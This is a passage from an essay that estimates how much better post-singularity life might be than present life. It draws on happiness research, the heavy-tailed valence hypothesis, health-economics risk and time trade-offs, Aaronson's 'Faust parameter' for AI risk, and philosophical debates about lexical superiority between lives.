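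So a flat line near the top of a survey's scale is poor evidence that k is small. The shallow slope in the middle is better evidence, because people there still have room to report a gain.

### Getting used to better things

Hedonic adaptation is another reason to expect a small k. The effect of a change on how people feel fades as they get used to it. In the extreme version, which the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell named the hedonic treadmill, people's expectations rise as their circumstances improve, so they end up no happier than before.

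The best-known evidence is Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman's *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who hadn't won and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners weren't happier than the non-winners, and they took less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers expected this because ordinary pleasures look dull next to the thrill of winning, and the new pleasures that money buys stop feeling new.

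With only 22 winners, the comparison would probably miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations. At Stevenson and Wolfers's slope, a difference that large goes with about six times the income, and some of the winners had won as little as $50,000. World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)* records that 48 per cent of the winners the researchers approached did not take part. The results are compatible with both complete adaptation and a fairly large lasting gain.

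Later studies found gains that last. Donnelly and colleagues describe a comparison that included 137 lottery winners, who won about $200,000 on average. The winners were more stressed in the year they won, but slightly better off psychologically two years later. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) reports a survey of a large sample of Swedish lottery players, taken between five and 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players for over a decade, and the effect showed no sign of fading. Because chance picks the winners, this is much better evidence that money causes satisfaction than a comparison of rich and poor people.

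However, Lindqvist and colleagues found significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health. The winners were especially more satisfied with their finances, which seems to explain much of the rise in their overall satisfaction. A hedonist could say that they gained money and were pleased with their finances, but didn't feel much more pleasure overall. On a desire theory, financial security makes most people's lives better because they want it, even if their mood doesn't change.

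People adapt to some changes more fully than others. Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, have generally found that the boost in happiness from getting married fades within a few years and that most widowed people slowly recover, while unemployment and severe disability often do lasting harm. The people with the most to gain from a singularity might therefore keep more of their gain than people who are already comfortable.

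The size of k depends heavily on how much of the gain in happiness fades. Suppose a singularity raises someone's reported happiness from 6 to 10, and three of those four points disappear over the next few years. With the neutral point at 2, k falls from 2 to 1.25.

Adaptation also covers several different processes. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have treated it too much like a sense organ adjusting to a constant stimulus, as when people stop noticing a smell. Someone may stop noticing their new kitchen, lower their hopes after a disappointment, or find new purposes after an injury. All three might produce the same survey answers, but on some theories of well-being they would not be equally good. Someone who finds new purposes has gained something that someone who only lowers their hopes may not have.

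A person might also keep the feeling but change how they use the scale. If everyone you know is delighted most of the time, you may call your own delight a 7. In a survey, this would look exactly like adaptation. This is one reason adaptation is weaker evidence about k over centuries than over the few years that panel studies cover. On an objective-list theory, neither adaptation nor a change in how people use the scale matters much, because a person's knowledge and friendships don't disappear when they get used to them.

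### A hundredfold range of feeling

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, argues in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019) that people's ratings are logarithmic compressions of what they feel. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it, as with earthquake magnitudes. A pain rated 10 could then be many times worse than one rated 8.

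In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) make a claim that surveys can test. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. They propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that such extremes are common enough to matter. The rival view is that the most intense are at most ten times as intense as the mildest, or that larger differences are too rare to matter.

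Some of the evidence comes from people who designed pain scales. People with cluster headaches, which are among the worst pains known, use a scale on which a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. Justin Schmidt, an entomologist who rated insect stings on himself, said that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and that ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting.

Ten steps on the headache scale cover a hundredfold range if they all follow the same rule, while Schmidt's scale covers that range in two. Both scales therefore imply that ratings compress pain, but by different amounts. Schmidt also compares pain by counting stings. If ten bee stings hurt ten times as much as one, then a bullet ant sting is 100 times as painful as a bee sting. But each extra sting probably adds less pain than the last, which would make the ratio smaller.

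They also point to bursts of activity in monkeys' brains. The sizes of these bursts have a heavy tail, meaning that very large bursts are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Intense feelings may come from large bursts, but a burst with 100 times the activity need not feel 100 times as good.

Their main new evidence is a survey of 97 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants described their most and second most pleasurable experiences, rated each on a 0 to 10 slider, and said how many times better the first was than the second. They did the same for pain. The median answer was two for both, and at least three-quarters of those who gave clear answers said 1.5 or more.

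These ratios don't fit the ratings. Someone who rates two pleasures at 10 and 9 implies that the first was only 1.1 times as good as the second. But 88 per cent of people described a larger ratio for pleasure than their own ratings implied, and 86 per cent did so for pain. Either the slider compresses differences near the top of the scale, or people exaggerate when they say how many times as intense one experience was as another.

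To get from a ratio of two to a range of 100, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue as follows:

1. A typical person's best experience is twice as intense as their second best.
2. It would take only about six steps of this size to cover a hundredfold range. (Six doublings give 64 and seven give 128.)
3. There are probably at least that many steps between the mildest feelings and the strongest.
4. So the range is probably at least a hundredfold.

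The third premise is the weak point. The best moment of a life may be far better than all the others, which may differ much less from one another. Suppose someone's best experience has an intensity of 10, their second best is a 5, and the rest run from 5 down to 1. Their best is twice as good as their second best, but the whole range is only tenfold, which matches the rival view.

The researchers also simulated people with 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences each, drawn from either a bell curve or a lognormal curve, which has a much longer upper tail. The lognormal version resembled the survey answers more closely. But they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the test compared the shapes of the distributions and not the sizes of the ratios. With 1,000 experiences, the lognormal curve they chose would typically make the best experience only about 1.2 times as good as the second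 best, not twice as good. They note that a wider curve could fit better. A few people who exaggerate would also give the answers a long tail, regardless of what anyone had felt.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call their support tentative and list many of the survey's problems. People may misremember old experiences, and some may be bad with numbers. They suggest testing future participants for exaggeration and asking them to keep diaries, though participants might have to keep one for years to record a peak experience. The survey recruited fewer than 100 people online, so its results are a reason to run a better survey.

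### What counts as one unit of pleasure

Even if people answered perfectly, it could be unclear what "100 times as intense" means. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy respond with a thought experiment in which someone starts in a neutral state, their pleasure rises very slowly, and they count each increase they notice. A person with a wide range of feeling would reach a higher count than a person with a narrow one, so their ranges would really differ, whatever numbers a survey used.

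This is a good answer to the objection that the range is only a matter of labels. But counting noticeable steps may give a different ratio from other measures. With many of the senses, people notice a change only when it is at least a certain percentage of what they already feel. If pleasure works like this and the threshold is 10 per cent, a hundredfold range contains only about 48 noticeable steps. The strongest pleasure would then be 48 times the mildest by the count of steps and 100 times by intensity. At a threshold of 30 per cent, the count would be about 18. A hedonist who wants to give a value for k has to choose between these measures, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

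### From one intense hour to a better year

k compares whole years, so a hundredfold range of feeling doesn't make k equal to 100. The invented day from earlier has a total of 8. If the mildest pleasure counts as 1 and the strongest as 100, replacing one neutral hour with an hour of the strongest pleasure raises the total to 108, so k is 13.5. If the strongest pleasure counts as only 10, the total rises to 18 and k is 2.25.

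So for a hedonist, if the upper tail is long, one blissful hour a day would be enough for a tenfold gain, whereas in the argument from peak moments every hour had to be blissful. But someone who already has one blissful hour a week has a daily average of about 22, not 8, and for them k is only about 5.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also apply the idea to national averages. They think the 0 to 10 scale may be "kinked", with roughly equal steps up to about 8 and far more feeling in the last two points. In many rich countries people rate their happiness at 7 or 8, which looks close to perfect, but the same answers are consistent with very different values of k. If 0 is neutral and the steps are equal, going from 8 to 10 gives a k of 1.25. If the last two points contain as much as the first eight, a 10 is worth 16 and k is 2. If a 10 is ten times as good as an 8, which is close to what they suggest,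 k is 10.

A kink would also explain why other researchers, such as Kaiser and Lepinteur, have found the steps nearly equal, since most people's everyday lives would lie below it. But the evidence for a kink comes from memories of extraordinary moments, while national averages come from people judging their lives as a whole. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy themselves doubt that satisfaction with life has the same range as pleasure. A person can feel overwhelming joy for an hour, but it is hard to see what it would mean to judge one's life 100 times as satisfactory as an acceptable one.

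If pain has an even longer tail than people assume, the largest gains might come from ending the worst suffering. The paper suggests that reducing one person's pain from a suicidal 10 to a survivable 8 could be worth more than taking many people from an annoying 6 to an ignorable 3. This wouldn't produce a large k for the person in severe pain, who may be below the neutral point, but it would raise the average a great deal.

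### Changing the set point

Everything discussed so far leaves the brain's own controls in place, but David Pearce, who proposed the gradients of pleasure described earlier, wants to change them. *The hedonistic imperative* (Pearce, 1995) predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will end all unpleasant experience, and outlines three biological stages. The first would add more neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, and weaken the feedback that restrains them. The second would boost serotonin, another messenger, associated with calm. The third would use gene therapy to permanently remove the genetic basis of suffering.

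Pearce's proposal depends on the idea of a set point, a usual level of mood to which a person tends to return. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* argues that the set point is different from the treadmill, which is the process by which the effects of events wear off. Two people might adapt equally fast to a promotion, but one might return to mild gloom and the other to good cheer.

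So Pearce doesn't have to stop adaptation. If someone's set point moved from 6 to 9, new pleasures would still fade and bad news would still hurt for a while, but the person would return to a 9 each time. Returning to a level that high isn't much of an objection to a large k.

Differences between people alive now give a rough idea of the size of this gain. In the phone survey, people's average feelings roughly followed a bell curve, and the person at the 15th percentile was close to the middle of the scale. If the middle is neutral, the median person is about 1.04 standard deviations above neutral and someone at the 99th percentile is about 3.4 above. Raising the median person's usual mood to the 99th percentile would therefore give a k of a little over 3. In the same data, having 17 times the income was associated with a k of about 1.5.

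This estimate has weaknesses. Some of the happiest people are happy because of their circumstances, and some may just tend to choose high ratings. A kink in the scale would also raise the estimate. Its advantage over most figures for k is that it assumes only moods that many people already have.

On an objective-list theory, a better mood is one good among several. *The Other Side of Happiness* (Bastian 2018) questions whether we should want to maximise pleasure and reduce pain, as Pearce's whole project assumes. Even a hedonist might worry that a permanent good mood would make people careless about danger or each other's grief. Pearce again answers by appealing to gradients of pleasure.

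Nobody knows how much pleasure a brain can produce, so we can't estimate how much better life could feel than it does for the happiest people alive. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss how a neuron must pause briefly after it fires. This limits how often it can fire, and perhaps how intense a feeling can become, but it doesn't show whether the strongest possible pleasure is twice or 1,000 times as intense as an ordinary one. The ear becomes less sensitive as sounds get louder, and if pleasure works the same way, ever stronger stimulation would bring smaller and smaller gains.

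Changing the chemistry may also have unwanted effects. Dopamine seems to have more to do with wanting things than with enjoying them, so Pearce's first stage might make people eager without making them much happier. The brain also tends to become less sensitive to drugs that raise dopamine, which is presumably why he wants to weaken the feedback. Some existing drugs make feelings less intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite studies in which a common painkiller dulled people's reactions to both pleasant and unpleasant things, and patients on antidepressants reported blunted emotions. Their more hopeful example is jhana meditation, a practice of deep concentration in which people report intense joy without drugs.

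Evolution may have kept feelings mild because intense ones probably use more energy, and an animal needs only enough pleasure to make it eat, mate and avoid danger. This suggests that our present range of feeling is narrow. But the reason for it is a past shortage of food, and people in a rich future could easily supply a brain with more energy. We don't know whether a human brain could use the extra energy to feel more, or would have to be rebuilt first.

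## What people's trade-offs of risk and time imply

Unlike rating scales, choices have no maximum value they can express. If someone would accept a 90 per cent risk of death to reach a new life, or give up ten years of their present life for one year of it, they presumably value it very highly. Health economists use both kinds of choice to set QALY weights, and the same methods can be used to estimate k.

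### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, an interviewer offers an imaginary treatment to someone with, say, severe arthritis. The treatment either cures the person completely or kills them at once. The interviewer lowers the chance of a cure until the person can't choose between the treatment and keeping the arthritis. If that happens at an 85 per cent chance of a cure, the weight for life with arthritis is 0.85.

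The reasoning comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. They considered someone whose preferences meet a few conditions:

- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings never go round in a circle.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same.

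Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. With a cure at 1 and death at 0, the treatment above has a utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, and arthritis must have the same. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so ratios of utilities depend on the decision to put death at 0.

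To find k, we move present life to the middle of the gamble and put post-singularity life at the top. Let present life have a utility of 1 and the new life a utility of k, and suppose that both would last equally long. If the risk of death is r, the gamble has a utility of (1 − r) × k. It is worth taking when this is above 1, which means when

r < 1 − 1/k.

At a k of 2 the highest acceptable risk is 50 per cent, and at a k of 10 it is 90 per cent. We can also calculate k from the highest risk someone would accept. If that risk is r, then k is 1 ÷ (1 − r), so a limit of 5 per cent implies a k of only about 1.05.

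### The time trade-off

A time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. In *Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off*, researchers asked patients with rheumatoid arthritis whether they would take an imaginary new treatment that would cure them fully but make them die sooner. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes how interviewers usually find the point at which a person is indifferent between the longer and the shorter life. Someone who expects to live another 20 years might choose between 20 years in a state of illness and 10 in perfect health. If they prefer the 20, the interviewer offers more healthy years, and if they prefer the 10, fewer.

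In an example from *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, a person who would give up 2 years out of 10 gives the illness a weight of 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. The study let people give up time in half-year steps, which are too coarse to measure extreme values of k. A person could give up 9.5 years, which implies a k of 20, or all 10, which implies an infinite k, but nothing in between.

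The person would swap T years of present life for T ÷ k years of post-singularity life. The table shows what both methods imply.

| k | Largest acceptable risk of death | Years of the new life worth 10 present years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 9.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1 (about five weeks) |

The standard gamble and the time trade-off often give different results. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* explains that each mixes a person's view of their health with their view of what they would have to give up. Answers to a standard gamble depend partly on how people feel about risk, and answers to a time trade-off depend partly on how they feel about the distant future.

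Suppose someone's true k is 2, but they discount future years at 3 per cent. The years they would give up come last and so matter least to them. They would therefore trade ten years of their present life for about 4.6 years of the new life instead of 5, and an interviewer would calculate a k of 2.2. An economist who then discounted those years again would count the person's impatience twice.

### Hospital patients who would not trade

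The best-known example of people refusing a time trade-off is the patients Bostrom cites, most of whom would give up at most a month for excellent health. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed these 414 patients at four American teaching hospitals for *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*. On average, the patients valued a year in their current health at 9.7 months in excellent health, which gives a k of about 1.24.

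The patients' answers varied widely. A report in the Los Angeles Times, *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, adds that 41 per cent would give up no time, while 6 per cent preferred two weeks or less of excellent health to a year as they were, so for them k was at least 26. If we calculate k for each patient and then take the average, this 6 per cent alone raises the result to at least 2.5.

These patients had illnesses such as pneumonia, heart disease and diabetes, and a fifth were in pain at least half the time. Only 31 per cent rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, so at least one patient in ten must have rated it lower and still refused to give up a single day. They would presumably have accepted excellent health if they could have had it without giving up any time, so their true k was above 1, and the method did not detect this.

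Tsevat and colleagues also found that the trade-offs correlated only modestly (0.28) with the patients' ratings of their quality of life. The ratings account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the trade-offs, which is a good reason not to treat a refusal to trade as a measurement of quality. Some of the rest may be chance, since people find these questions hard.

Tsevat told the Los Angeles Times that he suspected the patients had adapted to their illness. In an earlier study of patients with HIV or AIDS, the answers stayed stable even as the disease progressed. If he is right, the low k is partly genuine, because excellent health would add less to these patients' lives than a healthy person imagines. When researchers asked the patients' relatives to guess the answers, a fifth made this mistake, overestimating by three months or more how much time the patient would give up.

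Older people don't always refuse, however. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) used a national survey of older Americans, who on average valued ten years in imperfect health the same as 6.86 in perfect health, which gives a k of 1.46. The longer period may explain part of the difference, since someone who gives up three years of ten still has seven in which to see people and finish things.

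### The Faust parameter

All of these questions are about health. There seems to be no representative survey of the risk people would accept for a very good outcome from AI, but a few individuals have given a number.

The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), which he wrote while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He imagines an AI that could explain consciousness and quantum gravity and prove theorems that people can't. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He writes that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

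Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* explains that his Faust parameter is a risk he would accept. Some readers had mistaken it for an estimate of the risk people face. What someone should do depends on both numbers. One commenter on the first post thought that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30 per cent. If that is right, someone with a Faust parameter of 0.02 should want AI research to stop. Aaronson then estimated the chance of an extinction in which the AI race plays a central part at about 2 per cent, which happens to match his Faust parameter.

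We can't use the 1 − 1/k rule to convert Aaronson's limit of 2 per cent into a k of 1.02. His prize is knowledge, and he doesn't mention health, wealth or a longer life. The risk also falls on everyone, not just the person choosing.

A website called *Should we build ASI* lets people vote on a gamble with a much better prize. There is a 90 per cent chance of a utopia in which people live as long as they want, without disease, and are richer than anyone alive today, and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. If the utopia added no years to life, a self-interested voter should vote yes at any k above 1.11. But it does add years, and someone who expected to live twice as long could vote yes even if each year were only 0.6 times as good as a year now. We can therefore learn almost nothing about k from a yes vote.

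### If most people refuse

Suppose a careful survey found that most people would not accept even a 2 per cent risk of death for the best life anyone could describe. Under the rule, k would be below 1.02 for most people, and claims of a tenfold improvement would be badly wrong.

This reasoning implies that people should accept implausibly large risks of death. On the 0 to 10 scale, curing someone's back pain gave a k of 1.25, so they should accept up to a 20 per cent risk of death for the cure. The person whose depression ended had a k of 5 and should accept up to 80 per cent. Hardly anyone would take a one-in-five chance of dying to be rid of back pain. Either satisfaction ratings greatly exaggerate what the cure is worth, or people's choices about death depend on more than how good their years would be.

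Prices suggest the second. Jones valued a 1 per cent risk of death at about $100,000 for an average American. Someone who refuses to take that risk for a wonderful life is acting as if the life were worth less than $100,000 to them. Yet many who refuse would probably pay all their savings for it. A small k may explain part of a refusal, especially for people who are already very happy, but it can hardly explain why someone would accept a risk of no more than 1 or 2 per cent.

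### Does a gamble measure how good a life is?

People may also be cautious about well-being itself. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a year of the new life would contain ten times as much pleasure as a year now. Ana would accept up to a 90 per cent risk of death to reach it, and Ben up to 40 per cent. The standard gamble gives Ana a k of 10 and Ben a k of 1.7. We could say that the new life would be less good for Ben, or that it would be equally good for both and Ben dislikes risk more.

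In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome gives the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" to the claim that one option is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them more good on average, weighted by probability. If the hypothesis is true, Ana's and Ben's utilities measure how good each life would be for them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis, because it shows only that some set of numbers describes a consistent person's choices. Those numbers could be, for example, the square roots of the amounts of good. Someone who chose by square roots would accept a 90 per cent risk only for a life at least 100 times as good.

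Broome is nevertheless sympathetic to the hypothesis. He doubts that amounts of good have a precise meaning before we weigh goods against each other, and weighing a possible gain against a risk is one way to do that. If we have no other measure of how much better the new life is, the gamble may give "ten times better" its meaning.

This is more convincing on some theories of well-being than on others. A hedonist has a measure, at least in principle, because pleasure has a duration and an intensity whether or not anyone gambles on it. They can say that Ben's k is 10 and that he is cautious. On a desire theory, the risk Ben would run is good evidence of how strongly he wants the new life, so 1.7 may be the right value of k.

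### Curvature over years of life

If caution and goodness are separate, we need an estimate of how cautious people are. Health economists have studied this by looking at how people value different lengths of life, and Bostrom relies on two of their papers. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) estimated the value of years of life in different states of health and found that each extra year adds less than the one before. Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006) found that a power function, in which utility is the number of years raised to an exponent, predicted people's answers best overall.

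Bostrom puts typical estimates of the exponent between 0.65 and 0.85. His middle value is 0.74, which he applied to QALYs. With that exponent, ten times as many QALYs give 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times the utility. The highest acceptable risk of death for a k of 10 is therefore 1 − 1 ÷ 5.5, or 82 per cent. The table shows how this risk changes with the exponent.

| Exponent | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
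|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no curvature) | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.74 | 40% | 82% | 97% |
| 0.65 | 36% | 78% | 95% |

At 0.74, a person should turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying, as Bostrom guesses most people would. He thinks many would still refuse if winning also paid $10,000. But the same person should accept a 39 per cent chance of death to double their years, and probably few people would.

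Curvature of this size therefore makes little difference to the puzzle. For someone with a k of 10 to accept a risk of no more than 2 per cent, the exponent would have to be about 0.009. That person would also refuse to take a 1 per cent risk of death to live twice as long.

Bostrom checks his results with an exponential function, on which utility approaches a maximum as QALYs accumulate. This function is more restrictive, though not by enough. For a person with 40 years left, his version still gives a limit of about 82 per cent when k is 10, and the limit can never exceed 85 per cent, however good the new life is.

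The k we infer from people's choices also depends on where we put the exponent. Bostrom raises the whole quality-weighted total to a power, so a year that is twice as good counts the same as two ordinary years. A time trade-off then gives the correct k, because the exponent applies equally to both sides of the swap, but a standard gamble gives a k that is too low. However, the estimates of the exponent come from people's attitudes to length of life, so we could instead apply it to length alone and multiply by k afterwards. In that case the gamble gives the correct k and the time trade-off gives one that is too high. A person whose k is 10 would swap ten present years for about five months of the new life, and an interviewer would record a k of about 22.

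Nobody has tested either version on lives ten times better or hundreds of years long. The curves describe choices between ordinary human lifespans, so we can't tell from them how much people would value a thousandth year of life.

### Doubts about the offer

People may also refuse because they don't believe the description. Respondents to a survey about arthritis know roughly what a healthy life is like, but for life after a singularity they have only someone else's description to rely on.

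Suppose an interviewer promises a life ten times as good, and the person thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that this is true and a 95 per cent chance that life would be much as it is now. On average, the new life is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 times as much as the current one. This doubt lowers the highest acceptable risk from 90 to 31 per cent. To lower it to 2 per cent, the person would have to think the promise had only about a 1 in 440 chance of being true.

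Suspicion that the new life could be terrible has a stronger effect. If someone sees a 20 per cent chance of a life at 10, a 60 per cent chance of one like the present, and a 20 per cent chance of one at −8, the average is 2 + 0.6 − 1.6 = 1. That is no better than their present life, so they should accept no risk to get it. They could refuse the gamble even if they fully agree that the promised life is ten times as good. They may also distrust the odds, and think the real risk is 20 per cent when a company that wants to go ahead says it is 2.

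The highest acceptable risk also depends on how bad the bad outcome is, and it may not be death. If the bad outcome has a value of b, where death is 0 and present life is 1, the limit becomes (k − 1) ÷ (k − b). When the good outcome is twice as good as present life (k = 2), the limit is 50 per cent if the bad outcome is death, 67 per cent if it is a life half as good as now, and 8 per cent if it is an outcome valued at −10. People disagree about what the bad outcome would involve. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on a forum, about 80 per cent of 21 respondents did not count humanity's loss of power to AI as "doom". Twenty-one volunteers can't represent anyone else, but a serious survey would have to tell people exactly what they were risking.

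### Other people and unfinished plans

Most people want to stay alive for reasons other than their own quality of life. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reports that five independent research groups all found that people who cared more about prolonging life gave up fewer years for better health, and that those who wanted to stay alive "at all costs" were reluctant to give up any.

Family is probably part of the reason. *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, a review, describes a Dutch study of time trade-offs. People who believed their loved ones would miss them gave higher weights to life in poor health, meaning that they would give up less of their lifespan to be healthy. Those who thought of being a burden gave lower weights, though neither belief affects how much pain an illness causes.

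Suppose a parent with 40 years left and a newborn child values their remaining life at 40 and seeing the child grow up at another 30. At a k of 10, they would swap the 40 years for 4 years of the new life if nothing else mattered. But they would miss most of the childhood, so they need 7 years to make up for it, and an interviewer would calculate a k of 40/7, or about 5.7. Someone with a book to finish or a business to pass on might answer in the same way. Whether 5.7 is a mistake depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would say it is, unless missing the childhood would make the parent's own years less pleasant. On a desire theory or a list that includes family, seeing the child grow up is part of how well the parent's life goes, so the parent is right to count it.

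The same parent would still accept a gamble with a risk of death of up to 84 per cent, because they would see the child grow up if they survived. The limit would fall to 2 per cent only if seeing the child grow up were worth about 440 times the rest of the parent's life.

The gamble on superintelligence differs from both methods because the risk is shared. If it goes wrong, the child dies too, and if it goes well, the child also gets the better life. A parent who cared equally about the two lives, and thought k was 10 for both, would accept the same 90 per cent risk of death as before. Few parents would, perhaps because they think it is acceptable to gamble with their own life but not with someone else's. The same objection applies to gambling with strangers' lives. In a world of eight billion people, Aaronson's 2 per cent means 160 million deaths on average, and most of those people would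 have had no say.

Caring about other people can also make someone more willing to take the risk. Bostrom points out that an old person might want to delay superintelligence for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person might want it sooner for the sake of a dying parent. He thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

Concern for future generations is less likely to cancel out. Suppose that without AI, humanity's future would contain 100 times as much well-being as the people alive now have left. Suppose also that later generations would reach the better life anyway, by a slower and safer route, so the gamble improves life only for people alive now. If k is 10, the gain is 9 units and the possible loss is the whole future, worth 100. The acceptable risk is then 9 ÷ 109, or about 8 per cent. If k is 3, meaning that life would become three times as good for everyone now alive, the acceptable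 risk is 2 ÷ 102, or 2 per cent, the same as Aaronson's figure.

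## Whether one scale can hold both kinds of life

The standard gamble and the time trade-off both assume that some number of present years is worth exactly one year of post-singularity life, but the two kinds of life might differ so much that no such number exists.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, illustrate the ordinary case with holidays. Someone prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. If we keep adding days to the Copenhagen trip, they will presumably change their mind at some point. Philosophers call goods like these Archimedean, which means that enough of the lesser good always matches the greater one. Whether k exists depends largely on whether years of life are like days in Copenhagen. There are four possibilities:

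- Both lives fit on one scale without a ceiling. Then k is finite, though it could be huge.
- Both lives fit on one scale with a ceiling. If a present year is worth 20 and no year can be worth more than 100, k is at most 5.
- The new life is lexically superior, meaning that it is better than any amount of present life. Then no finite k is large enough.
- The two lives are on a par or incomparable. Then there is no single k.

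A single scale leaves room for enormous differences. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy and wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with it. If "a few" means ten, those seconds were about 30 million times as good as ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect hyperbole, but even this figure is finite, so it fits on a single scale. Dostoevsky then added that one might give up all of life for such bliss, which is closer to lexical superiority.

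### The oyster and the composer

In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a life rich in knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He argued that the oyster-like life has more value if it is long enough. If the rich life lasts a million years and each of its years is worth 10,000 oyster-like years, the oyster-like life has more value once it exceeds ten billion years. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he thought they would be wrong.

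This conclusion assumes that value builds up in a life over time, much as electric charge builds up in an object, and that a late year adds as much as an equally good early one. Broad (1938) set out this assumption in *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy* and found it less plausible the more carefully he stated it. He thought a person might carry such a charge in their character and dispositions, but he couldn't see how an experience could carry one. He also noted that people often assume they can add up the value of each good separately, although two goods may be worth more together than apart.

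Crisp (1997) uses a similar pair of lives to reach the opposite conclusion. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as you like.

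Crisp's example is aimed at Jeremy Bentham's hedonism, on which the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. If Haydn's average hour contains 1,000 times as much pleasure as the oyster's, the oyster's life becomes better after 77,000 years. Crisp rules out the objection that the oyster's pleasure would fade by stipulating that it enjoys its ten millionth bask as much as its first. He still expects many people to choose Haydn's life. They may agree with John Stuart Mill that no amount of a lower pleasure can make up for losing a "higher" one.

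In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit imagines choosing between two futures. He could live for another 100 years of extremely high quality, which he calls the Century of Ecstasy, or live for ever in the Drab Eternity, where nothing is bad but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Each drab day has the same small value for him, so on a single additive scale the Eternity would eventually be worth more than the Century. Parfit prefers the Century and concludes that the two lives don't belong on one scale. He thinks the Century is better in quality, and that no number of drab days could be as good for him.

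Lexical superiority works like the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baa" because "a" comes before "b", and later letters count only when the earlier ones are the same. If ecstasy is lexically superior to muzak, a person should compare lives by their amounts of ecstasy first and consider muzak only to break ties. This is different from giving ecstasy an infinite value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that if one year were infinitely valuable, it would be hard to see how two could be better.

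They also distinguish strong superiority from weak superiority. Strong superiority means that any amount of the better good beats any amount of the other. Weak superiority means only that some amount of the better good beats any amount of the other. The philosopher James Griffin gives an example of the weak kind, in which fifty years at a very high level are better than any number of years barely worth living. Weak superiority is much easier to believe, because if post-singularity life were strongly superior to ours, even a minute of it would be better than a thousand years of love and friendship as we know them.

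In all these examples, though, a good human life is the better of the two lives compared. To say anything about k, we would have to put present life in the oyster's place, and another of Parfit's points makes this difficult. He considers people who can hear good music only a few times in their lives, and others who often hear music nearly as good. If this were the only difference, he would stop believing that the first group's world was worse. The drab life troubles him mainly because the best things have disappeared from it. But present life does contain love, beauty and understanding, even if not enough of them. A future with more of them might have a large k, but it would not be superior to the present in Parfit's sense unless it also had goods that we lack entirely.

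There could be goods that no amount of any human pleasure would match. Crisp points out that "higher" and "lower" pleasures are relative. He would prefer the taste of a certain café's cappuccino to any amount of the pleasure of scratching an itch, but he wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of the cappuccino. Reading philosophy might in turn be a lower pleasure compared with something no human has felt. We have no direct evidence of this, since nobody can compare the two.

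### Intuitions about very long lives

The oyster cases depend on how we react to lengths of time that nobody can imagine. If Haydn's hours are a thousand times as good as the oyster's, the oyster overtakes him after 77,000 years. If they are a million times as good, it takes 77 million years. Most people who choose Haydn would probably feel equally sure about both figures, which suggests that they aren't weighing the extra time and may just be thinking "a very long time".

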